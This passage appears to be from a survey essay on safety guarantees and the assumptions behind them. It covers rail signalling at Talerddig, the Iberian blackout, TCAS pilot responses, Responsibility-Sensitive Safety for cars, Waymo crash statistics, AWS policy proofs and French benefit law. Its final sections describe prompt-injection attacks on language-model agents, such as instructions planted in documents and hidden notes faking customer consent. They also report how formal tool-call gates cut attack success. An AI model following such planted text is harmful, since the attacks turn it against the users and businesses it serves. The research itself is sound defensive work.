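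The train's automatic sanders should have dropped sand in front of the wheels to restore grip, but they did not work. RAIB found two electrical faults that could each have disabled them, and judged an intermittent relay the more likely cause. Staff had tested the sanders the day before and seen sand come out, but the test button used a circuit that bypassed the relay, so the test could not reveal a relay fault. The driver had a separate emergency sander but did not use it. In RAIB's simulations, working automatic sanders prevented the collision even at a reduced flow of sand.

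The driver had also released the brakes for about 5.5 seconds during the approach, as drivers usually did when their route went straight through at higher speed. The display may have contributed to this, because a warning for one speed limit could hide the early warning for the next. When RAIB simulated the same approach without sand but with the brakes held on, the train stopped about 30 m past the marker, still inside the loop.

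The signalling design assumed a predictable braking rate, whatever the state of the rails. Its engineers wrote in 2010 that they could not allow for every level of adhesion "without making the system overly conservative in normal operation", and they relied on the driver's judgement when rails were very slippery. Allowing for low adhesion would have meant planning for much longer stopping distances, since a train travelling at 125 km/h needs about 0.7 km to stop if it brakes at 0.88 m/s², but 2.0 km at 0.3 m/s².

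Other decisions relied on the same braking rate. British signalling normally keeps 180 m of track clear beyond a stop signal, but the project was allowed to provide only 81 m because the equipment would supervise every train. For the same reason, a seven-page generic document replaced a detailed study of overruns at each location. It quoted a maximum rate of two violations of a speed or distance limit per billion hours of train operation. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate from experience would take 1.5 billion hours without a violation. The operator's 24 trains of this type, running 16 hours a day, would need more than 10,000 years to accumulate those hours.

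RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies had recognised how much the line now depended on working sanders. It lists the mismatch between the signalling and the trains as a possible underlying factor. The shorter clear distance was not decisive by itself, because a train passing the marker at 54 km/h and slowing at 0.32 m/s² needs about 350 m to stop, so 180 m would not have been enough either.

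No theorem covered the trains or the track at Talerddig. Platzer and Quesel's result would have applied only if it assumed a braking rate that the rails could support. A proof that assumed 0.88 m/s² would have been valid but would not have described the conditions there. Under an assumed rate of 0.3 m/s², the driver would have had to brake much earlier to meet the proof's conditions.

The train operator has since rewired the test button so that it tests both parts in which RAIB found electrical faults, the relay and the sanders' isolation switch. It has also briefed drivers on the emergency sander. A railway standard issued in March 2025 no longer supports a generic overrun assessment that relies only on automatic train protection. RAIB asked Network Rail, which owns the track, to review whether the assumptions behind the original assessment still hold.

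### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, weaknesses in voltage and reactive power control, and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain.

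Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but many Spanish solar and wind plants kept a fixed ratio of reactive to active power regardless of the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only about 10 Mvar, and the voltage rises. If the voltage rises far enough, protection devices disconnect plants, which then absorb nothing, and the voltage rises further.

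That feedback spread through Spain within about half a minute. One of the first large losses, near Granada, occurred when a protection device disconnected plants before the voltage had reached the legal limit. Spain also allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, above the usual continental European ceiling of 420 kV, which left less room for a sudden rise.

Early public debate about the Iberian blackout focused on the large share of renewable energy and on low inertia. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy rotating generators, which slows changes in frequency. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the grid would have lost synchronism even with much higher inertia. The panel identified ineffective voltage control in Spain as the key problem. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout,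 says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports the same judgement from Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president.

The connected plants were assumed to keep the voltage within limits after a disturbance, but they did not. There was no formal guarantee of the grid's voltage behaviour. The N-1 rule did not cover the event either, because the first losses caused others.

Spain's grid operator has since kept more conventional plants running to support the voltage, and in June 2025 the regulator approved rules that let renewable plants help control it. According to Digital Substation, the panel also recommended that operators install more synchronised measuring devices, since the existing ones were too sparse to reconstruct all the oscillations. It also recommended that operators test at least every three years whether plants can restart a dead grid.

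### Physics, ranges and people

None of these investigations found an error in the laws of motion or the circuit laws. At Talerddig and in Spain, a physical quantity left the range the safety argument relied on. Friction at Talerddig was too low for the assumed braking, and power plants in Spain absorbed too little reactive power. People had set both ranges, one through a signalling design and the other through grid rules. At Überlingen and Washington, the main failures were in how crews, controllers and authorities divided responsibility, although an altimeter error also contributed at Washington. These four accidents were chosen for their prominence, so they cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

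Computers can also fail inside the part of a system that engineers regard as well controlled. RAIB's *Cambrian Coast line* (2019) covers a 2017 software failure on the same signalling installation as at Talerddig. After a computer restarted, trains stopped receiving temporary speed limits, though a screen wrongly showed the limits as loaded. In 2026, RAIB began a preliminary examination of another train control system failure on the same route, near Welshpool. Proving the software's logic correct could help with faults like the one in 2017, provided the specification covers restarts.

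Conditions on Line 14 are nearly the opposite of those on the Welsh line. RATP controls the tunnel, the trains, the doors and the software, so it can ensure that most of the proofs' assumptions hold. The Welsh railway had to run through autumn leaves, and one company owned its trains, another operated them and a third supervised them from the track. The Paris line's better record is therefore evidence that proof works in combination with a controlled operating domain, but it is little evidence of how the same software would perform outdoors.

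Three of the four accidents followed warnings about the assumption that later failed. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS's. Controllers in Washington had repeatedly raised concerns about a mid-air collision. In 2007, RAIB recommended a review of the adhesion assumptions for the type of signalling later installed at Talerddig, and the safety regulator reported in 2014 that the review had been done.

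The Welsh design documents already stated that they assumed normal adhesion, just as a proof would have required the engineers to state the braking rate they assumed. Somebody still had to check that each train could brake at that rate on an ordinary October evening. The sander test was part of that check, but it bypassed the circuit that probably failed.

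## Studies of guarantees that depend on human behaviour

At Überlingen and Washington, safety depended on what crews and controllers would do. Any guarantee that involves people depends on assumptions about the range of their behaviour. The simplest case is a pilot who gets an instruction to climb from a collision avoidance system. The designers state their assumption about the pilot's response in seconds and units of acceleration, so researchers can check it against radar recordings.

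### Pilots told to climb

TCAS and ACAS X both assume that a pilot responds to a first advisory within 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. For a strengthened advisory, a development version of ACAS X assumed a third of g, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* explains that TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting the assumed pilot response in each direction and picking the one that gives more vertical separation. If the pilot responds more slowly than assumed, the other direction might have been better.

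Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, checked the assumption against 12 months of radar data from busy European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. After 8 seconds, a pilot who matches the assumption has been accelerating for 3 seconds and, from level flight, is climbing at about 1,450 ft/min. Allowing 300 ft/min for measurement error, they sorted the responses to the main types of advisory as follows:

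| Advisory | Cases | As assumed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 282 | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 342 | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

The radar picture updated only every 4 seconds, which was too slow to measure each pilot's delay. But slow reactions do not explain most of the missing responses. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb advisory after 8 seconds, 22 still had the advisory 4 seconds later. Twenty of those had still done nothing, and the other two were moving the wrong way. Crews in level flight did worst. Of the 22 told to climb, two responded as assumed and 15 did not respond at all.

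The safe regions proved for ACAS X depend on how pilots respond. In the earlier example of two aircraft flying level and closing at 800 ft/s, a climb advisory was provably safe from about 8,900 ft if the pilot took 5 seconds to respond. If the pilot then climbs at 500 ft/min instead of 1,500, the aircraft needs 12.5 seconds to gain 100 ft, and the safe distance grows to about 14,500 ft. Designers could cover such pilots by alerting earlier, but this would cause more needless alerts. No distance is enough for a pilot who ignores the advisory, so a bound that allowed for every observed response would guarantee nothing.

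Later advisories can't be relied on to correct the first. Pilots responded weakly or in the opposite direction to more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one. There were few such cases, and Michalski and Drozdowski used a stricter measure for this count, which even a pilot who responds as assumed can fail at 8 seconds. Still, the proofs in which ACAS X can correct a mild first advisory with a second assume that the pilot will follow the second.

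American data are similar. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, cite an earlier estimate that US crews complied with 41 per cent of climb advisories and 59 per cent of descend advisories. The test was lenient, since an aircraft passed if it reached 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds. At that rate, gaining 100 ft takes 15 seconds, compared with 4 seconds at the advised rate. An older study, cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), found that pilots partially complied in 64 per cent of cases and moved in the opposite direction in 23 per cent, so they fully complied in at most 13 per cent.

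### Why crews disobey, and how much it matters

Many of these crews had good reasons. US rules let a crew decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it. Londner and Moss also cite an analysis in which 51 per cent of US advisories came when the aircraft already had the standard 500 ft of vertical separation. EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15 per cent of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitudes too, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot.

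Aircraft passed closer together on average when crews did not respond to advisories. In encounters that ended within 1,000 ft vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, the average vertical gap after a climb advisory was 297 ft for the 17 aircraft whose crews did not respond and 625 ft for the two whose crews responded as assumed. After a descend advisory, the average was 250 ft for nine aircraft without a response and 393 ft for five with the assumed one. Two and five cases are too few for firm conclusions, and FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL acknowledged the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether safety had suffered.

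Instead of assuming an ideal pilot, safety analysts can use a probability that the pilot responds, but an average probability can understate the risk. Suppose pilots respond to advisories 90 per cent of the time in harmless encounters and 30 per cent of the time in dangerous ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A simulation that uses the 60 per cent average for every encounter predicts that pilots will ignore 40 per cent of advisories in dangerous encounters, when they actually ignore 70 per cent. Londner and Moss estimated the probability of a response from features of each encounter, such as altitude and vertical speed, and then simulated safety-critical encounters. Giving every pilot the average probability instead made the collision risk look lower.

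*Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2019) cites an overall response probability of only 0.56 from a model of this kind. The strongest influences on that probability were whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical motion and whether the aircraft was approaching one of two parallel runways. In the paper's own simulations, random variation in pilots and sensors had its largest effect on the extremes of the miss distances, where collisions happen.

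Engineers can also reduce the human role. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director, so the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre or the display can guide the pilot through it. When the autopilot flies, the assumed acceleration depends on a machine whose response engineers can test. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot, and the other aircraft may not have this function.

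### A following distance for cars

The designers of a self-driving car cannot control, or even advise, the other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane road, which cannot prevent a crash if one of them swerves into it. A car that allowed for the worst that every other driver might do could not drive at all. RSS therefore formalises the legal duty of care as a set of rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

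The rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car, ρ its response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time and b the least braking it will then apply. The front car's speed is u and its hardest possible braking is B. The first three terms are the train controller's stopping distance S, with ρ in place of T. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. When the real gap falls below d, the rear car must respond within ρ by braking at b or harder.

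The table shows the formula applied to two cars travelling at 30 m/s, with illustrative values for one cautious and one ordinary set of assumptions. The last row gives the number of cars, assuming each is 5 m long.

| | Cautious | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Response time ρ | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration during response, a | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Rear car's least braking, b | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Front car's hardest braking, B | 9 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
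| Required gap | 118 m | 39 m |
| Cars per lane per hour | 880 | 2,450 |

Both columns use the same formula, and the bound is exact for each set of assumptions. Changing only the assumptions triples the gap and cuts the lane's capacity by almost two-thirds. The 2017 paper requires a policy to be useful as well as sound, because overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. This requirement creates pressure to use the assumptions in the ordinary column.

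Neither gap is long enough if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. Under each column's worst-case assumptions for the rear car, that car hits the wreck at 26 m/s with the ordinary gap and 20 m/s with the cautious one. Railways avoid this risk by requiring each train to stop before a fixed point whatever the train ahead does, so they don't subtract the front train's braking distance from the gap. On a motorway at 30 m/s, the same rule would require gaps of 95 m even under the ordinary assumptions.

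### Freedom from blame

The rear car in that pile-up kept the required gap and braked as required, so under RSS it did not cause the crash. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the aim as guaranteeing that a car will not cause an accident, rather than that it will not be in one. RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to make the proper response.

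*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), explains that two cars approaching each other on a narrow road share the duty to avoid a collision. The safe distance allows for the worst behaviour of both cars during the response time, followed by braking. At 15 m/s each, under the ordinary assumptions, each car needs 29 m to stop, so the safe distance is 58 m. If one driver never brakes, the cars collide, and passengers in the car that braked on time may be hurt even though that car is blameless.

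If everyone follows the rules, a car that is never to blame for a collision will also never be in one. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls this a utopia with no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* proves a safety theorem for two cars travelling in the same direction. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the general structure as an assume-guarantee relationship, in which a theorem guarantees safety if stated assumptions hold. On a real road, the assumptions include how every nearby driver behaves, and a manufacturer can verify only its own car's behaviour.

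Despite this, the rules are easy to check. A car can evaluate the gap formula continuously with a little arithmetic, so engineers can use it in a runtime monitor around an unverified driving program. After a crash, investigators can compare each car's recorded speed, gap and braking with the rules. The rules therefore provide a precise output guarantee about the automated car, but whether a crash happens still depends on other road users.

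### Predicting every lawful movement

Following distances cover only the car ahead. At a junction, a planner has to account for the parts of the road that other people might occupy over the next few seconds. Set-based prediction bounds those areas, first by physics and then by traffic law.

If a car can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, about the limit of its tyres, then after t seconds it can be up to 4t² metres from where it would have been at constant velocity. That is 4 m after 1 second, 16 m after 2 and 36 m after 3. A lane is about 3.5 m wide, so within a second the car could be in the next lane. An automated car travelling at 15 m/s with the ordinary braking above needs 3 seconds to stop. By then, the physically possible positions of one neighbouring car can cover an entire junction, leaving no route through it that avoids them all.

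Predictions of where a car could go become usable when they assume that it obeys traffic law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the usual method, which computes every reachable position and then removes those that break a rule. In the paper's example of a road with a no-passing sign, this method can leave positions beyond the forbidden areas that a car could have reached only by breaking the rule on the way. The paper's own method avoids that error by applying the rule to the whole movement, which produces a set guaranteed to contain all the car's legal behaviour.

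This set is sound only for drivers who obey the law. If it is computed for a speed limit of 50 km/h and a car is doing 60, the car can be 8 m beyond the predicted area after 3 seconds. Engineers can test such assumptions by replaying recorded traffic and counting how often a real road user leaves the set. They also need to count how often the planner has no safe move, because a set that covers the whole road is never wrong but leaves the planner nowhere to go. Each traffic rule added to the assumptions shrinks the set, so the planner runs out of safe moves less often but more drivers leave the set. The proof supplies neither count.

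*Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes measuring predictions similarly, by how often the predicted area contains the real path and how large that area is. It considers physics and formal traffic rules suitable for static and predictable scenes, and trains a neural model for the rest. It notes that earlier learned predictors are not guaranteed to cover as many real paths as possible in the smallest area.

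### Why a cautious robot freezes

Pedestrians can turn or stop almost at once, and few formal rules govern how they walk. If each can walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction, then after t seconds a person could be anywhere in a circle of radius 1.5t metres around their starting point. In the experiments described earlier, robots froze at a density of 0.55 people per square metre. People standing in a regular grid at that density are about 1.35 m apart, and their circles cover all the ground between them after 0.64 seconds. At 0.2 people per square metre, this takes 1.05 seconds.

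Beyond that time, no place in the crowd is provably free of people, so no path through it is provably safe. Standing still does not satisfy the specification, because someone can walk into a stationary robot. Designers can weaken the specification so that the robot only has to be stationary when contact occurs. A robot that can stop within about half a second may then creep forward, but one that needs longer has to wait until the crowd thins. Like RSS, the weaker specification restricts the robot from causing collisions but does not guarantee that nobody will collide with it.

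The problem also occurs outside crowded pavements. Sun and colleagues count a self-driving car that creeps across a junction as a milder case of the same failure, and cite related problems in factory robots that work beside people and robots that help people dress. They treat both this failure and overaggressive movement, such as merging too quickly into a stream of pedestrians, as part of a broader mismatch between the pace of robots and people.

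### Ways around freezing, and their price

Better predictions of each person's path do not prevent freezing on their own, so one remedy is to assume that people will make room for the robot. The guarantee then excludes anyone who does not cooperate, such as a person looking at a phone or a child testing whether the robot will stop. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that tries to make freezing rarer without relying on cooperation, in crowds of up to one person per square metre. The method predicts which nearby pedestrians could trap the robot, marks a zone around them and steers the robot away from it early. *Frozone* notes, however, that avoiding freezing completely above a certain density is hard without human cooperation.

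Many designers of driverless cars predict where people are likely to go rather than everywhere they could go. *Probability Estimation for Predicted-Occupancy Grids in Vehicle Safety Applications* (2025) explains that the current motion of traffic predicts its movement well for less than about a second, after which drivers' motives and reactions to each other dominate. Its method divides the road into cells and uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on examples, to estimate the probability that each cell will be occupied. A planner can then route the car through a cell that someone could reach but almost certainly won't.

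A probabilistic guarantee does not rule out the worst case. If a planner allows a one-in-a-million chance of collision per manoeuvre, a fleet will have an average of 100 collisions in 100 million manoeuvres, provided the probabilities are right. By the 3/n rule, confirming a probability that small requires about three million independent manoeuvres without a collision, under the same conditions.

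A planner can also start from a narrow prediction and widen it when somebody departs from it. *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* describes an earlier model that estimates its own prediction errors and uses them to set error bounds. As with any monitor that triggers a fallback, the weakness is the delay before the planner responds. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, its planner assumes that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. The planner immediately allows for every possible movement, but the car covers 5 m before it brakes, and at 6 m/s² it needs another 8.3 m to stop. It reaches the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s. To prevent this, the car would have to slow down for everyone standing near the kerb, although the great majority never step out.

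### Driverless cars and the argument from miles

None of these forms of proof covers an ordinary city street, so the main public evidence about driverless cars is statistical. Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless taxi service that publishes its mileage, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury (0.67 per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers) and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death.

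The result for serious crashes is strong despite the small numbers. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the expected number could plausibly be as high as 9, which would still be an 84 per cent reduction. The result for all injuries depends partly on Waymo's adjustment for the 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes that it assumes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

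Differences between crash types suggest how far one careful car can protect itself from others. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96 per cent fewer than the 404 expected. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected, and these made up about half of their remaining injury crashes. The front-to-rear count includes crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car, which Waymo cannot rule out whatever following distance it keeps.

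An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found a smaller but still large benefit. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Other companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

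Miles driven have a great advantage over a theorem because they include speeding drivers, distracted pedestrians and everything else that nobody thought to model. But they yield an average for roads like those already driven, not a limit on what can happen. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow. The miles also accumulate over many versions of the software, so a new version is credited with miles that earlier versions drove.

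The rarer a harm is, the more miles it takes to show that its rate is low. In the US, there is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below one per 100 million would take 300 million miles without a death, more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo says that its crash statistics do not establish whether its cars are safe enough. Before each release, it argues that they are in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and it later uses the statistics to check that argument.

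### When people adapt to the machine

Both the statistics and the models assume that people will go on behaving as they did when researchers observed them, but people who use automation often change their behaviour. IIHS says that many drivers put too much trust in partial automation, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to be ready to take over, and that the monotony of supervising it can make them less attentive. Partial automation therefore weakens any safety argument that relies on an alert driver as the fallback. If the driver rarely has to take over, they get less practice and have less reason to watch.

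Pilots adapt too, in the opposite direction. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* treats false alarms as harmful mainly because they affect what pilots then choose to do. A designer who makes TCAS alert earlier, to allow for slow pilots, also produces more needless alerts, which may teach crews to respond less. The disturbance set then depends on the controller, so the engineer cannot measure it once and treat it as fixed. The ordinary braking example did not have this problem, because the gap the car leaves does not affect how wet the road is.

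People outside a driverless car have similar incentives. Pedestrians who learn that it always yields have a reason to step out in front of it, and drivers who see a 118 m gap have a reason to merge into it, after which the automated car must drop back to restore the gap. Such behaviour could greatly affect the crash statistics. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, a reduction of 93 per cent. If pedestrians had stepped out three times as often, at the same risk each time, there would have been 21 such crashes, a reduction of 77 per cent.

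There is some evidence against a large effect so far. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, so its safety record already includes years in which people there could learn how its cars behave. But the headline figures are totals since the service began, which can hide a recent change. A model of pedestrians fitted to recordings of human-driven traffic has a more basic weakness, because nobody in those recordings was responding to a driverless car.

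## Guarantees for software agents working under written rules

Institutions write down many of their rules, whereas drivers and pedestrians follow few exact ones. For example, a company lists who may open which files, and a benefits office works from a statute. Engineers can translate such rules into logic and prove what software that follows them can do, without having to measure physical quantities such as friction or brake wear. The software still has to receive true facts, and people may behave differently once they know the rules.

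### Every request an access policy allows

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud computing provider, write access policies that state who may do what to their data. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, introduced Zelkova, a tool that turns each policy into a formula. The formula has three variables: the principal p (the person or program making the request), the action a and the resource r. It is true for exactly the requests that the policy grants. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of an identity called Ace, in account 111, that may read a collection of photographs:

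p = "111/Ace" and a = "GetObject" and r begins with "Photo/"

Suppose the specification is that nobody outside account 111 may read the photographs. The checker uses a solver to look for a request that satisfies the formula but breaks the specification. No such request exists, because p would have to equal "111/Ace" without beginning with "111/". This proves that the policy meets the specification for every possible request. If the policy also granted access to everyone, the solver would return a counterexample such as p = "999/Bob". The owner could then add a statement denying access to outsiders, which would override any permission, and run the check again.

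When the solver runs out of time, AWS's check for public access treats the data as public and blocks access. This favors security, but it can lock out legitimate users.

Policies can also interact. In another case from Barnett and colleagues, the photographs belong to account 222. Their owner grants access to account 111, whose administrator grants it to Ace. The two policies together give Ace access, but the owner's policy never mentions Ace, so a checker that examined each policy separately would wrongly conclude that Ace has none. Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled this delegation explicitly. They tested their model against the real authorization engine and its documentation, much as engineers tested the robot arm's model against recordings. The tests led AWS to amend the documentation.

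In 2024, AWS deployed a new authorization engine written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes the four years of work needed to build an engine that makes the same decisions as its predecessor. The engine controls access to more than 200 services, and AWS says it handles over 1.2 billion requests per second.

These bounds are about as tight as a bound can be, because the formula describes exactly the requests that the policy grants. The specification may still match poorly with what the customer cares about. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) report in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that one of Zelkova's tests for "public" is whether a policy admits more than a set number of internet addresses, which somebody had to choose. An access proof also cannot prevent an authorised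 employee from reading the photographs and selling them.

### A benefit statute as a program

A statute usually states a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others. To turn it into a program, programmers define each quantity the law mentions, such as a household's income, and write each article as a condition on those quantities. Exceptions take priority over the general rule.

*Catala* (2021) presents a language designed for this work and uses it to formalise the whole calculation of French family benefits. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. One article lifts the income cap for single-child families in overseas territories, which in simplified form becomes:

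cap applies = true, unless (overseas and children = 1)

The developers compared their program with OpenFisca, a separate model of French taxes and benefits, and found that the two handled this exception differently.

The family benefits program runs an online simulator. A much larger example is French income tax. The tax authority has calculated it for decades with rules written in its own language, M, and applies them to about 40 million households.

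A program that encodes a French statute returns an exact answer for any given inputs. But no proof can show that the program matches the statute, because the statute is written in French, not formal logic, so lawyers and programmers have to compare the two. The inputs can also require judgement. Under French law, family benefits go to the person who has actual and permanent care of the child. The program takes that person's identity as an input, but an official has to decide who it is, and in a dispute a court may have to.

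### Checking an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which ask other software to do something, such as cancel a booking or send money. Since nobody can prove what the model will request, several recent systems put a gate between the model and its tools. The gate checks each call against a formal policy before the call runs, like the monitor that let an unverified program drive a train.

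Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write their policies in Lean, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. Their gate allows a call only if

(some permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check failed to run)

In an online shop, a requirement might be that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. The last condition blocks the call if the data needed for a check is missing. Sankar and colleagues proved in advance that the gate applies this formula correctly for every policy and every history of earlier events. The gate takes its facts from the shop's database and a log of events, never from the model's statements. If someone hides a note in a document to claim that the customer has agreed, the note therefore has no effect on the gate.

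*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate a company's written policy into simple rules. An ordinary program then applies the rules in about 3 microseconds per call.

Other designs check more than the current call. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues record which documents and messages could have influenced each action. Their gate can then block an email to an outsider that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. Before the first step runs, *Soteria* (2026) proves that an agent's whole plan complies with the policy. *Tether* (2026) proves that a policy preserves chosen properties over action sequences of any length.

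The table shows results for the first two systems. The customer-service tests come from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. In the attack tests, someone tries to make the agent do harm, for example by planting instructions in a document it reads. The last two columns show success on legitimate tasks.

| System and test | What counts as a violation | Violations without gate | Violations with gate | Tasks completed without gate | Tasks completed with gate |
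|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, customer service | Conversations in which a forbidden call changed something | at least 2% | 0% | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, direct attacks | Successful attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| NOMOS, airline | Changes to records that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | Changes to records that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
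| NOMOS, banking attacks | Successful attacks | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |

The two systems' violation rates are not comparable, because the systems use different models, policies and units. LeanGuard's violation rate of zero for customer service follows from its theorem, since the same formal policy defines both the gate and what counts as a violation. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so their remaining violations include breaches of clauses that the gate's own rules had missed.

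On the airline tasks, the gate raised the success rate because a forbidden change to a booking usually makes the task fail. The agent also made only 116 changes with the gate, compared with 353 without it. On the retail tasks, it made 582 changes with the gate and 611 without it, so inactivity cannot explain the fall in violations there.

### Bounds that permit too little

LeanGuard's attack test shows how such a guarantee can become nearly vacuous. Sankar and colleagues let the agent read records but not change them. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. In travel, finance and law, tasks that required a change failed. Some harm also remained possible, because an agent can give dangerous medical advice without calling any tool.

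One repair by Yu and colleagues involved a similar trade-off. In a simulated workplace chat system, it reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

The bound may be looser still in a medical test from *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026). They translated an 88-rule policy for handling patient records into Cedar, a formal policy language, and replayed recorded agent runs through it. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked between 94 and 100 per cent of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues counted these blocks as violations caught and did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. A live agent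 might have done both and carried on.

Some systems have a fallback that always satisfies the policy. In *SEVerA* (2026), the agent's fallback is to transfer the customer to a human, which it did in 15.6 per cent of retail cases and 21.6 per cent of airline cases. Like a train's emergency stop, the transfer is safe but has a drawback, in this case the staff time it takes. Its safety also depends on the human making a better decision than the agent would.

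### Translating plain language into rules

Proofs about a gate start from the formal policy, so they cannot reveal errors in translating the written policy. Yu and colleagues counted such errors and found structural defects in 29 of the 79 rules that their language model proposed for the airline and 7 of the 53 it proposed for the retailer. For example, the retailer's policy requires authenticating customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed.

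A simple program repaired or rejected these rules by comparing them with the list of available tools. In a separate experiment without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can pass such checks and still mean the opposite of the policy. One telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying earlier successful conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Translation went better in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), where a model translated the τ²-bench airline policy in a single step and the result was right on 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. Sankar and colleagues had people review and correct their 45 rules before using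 them.

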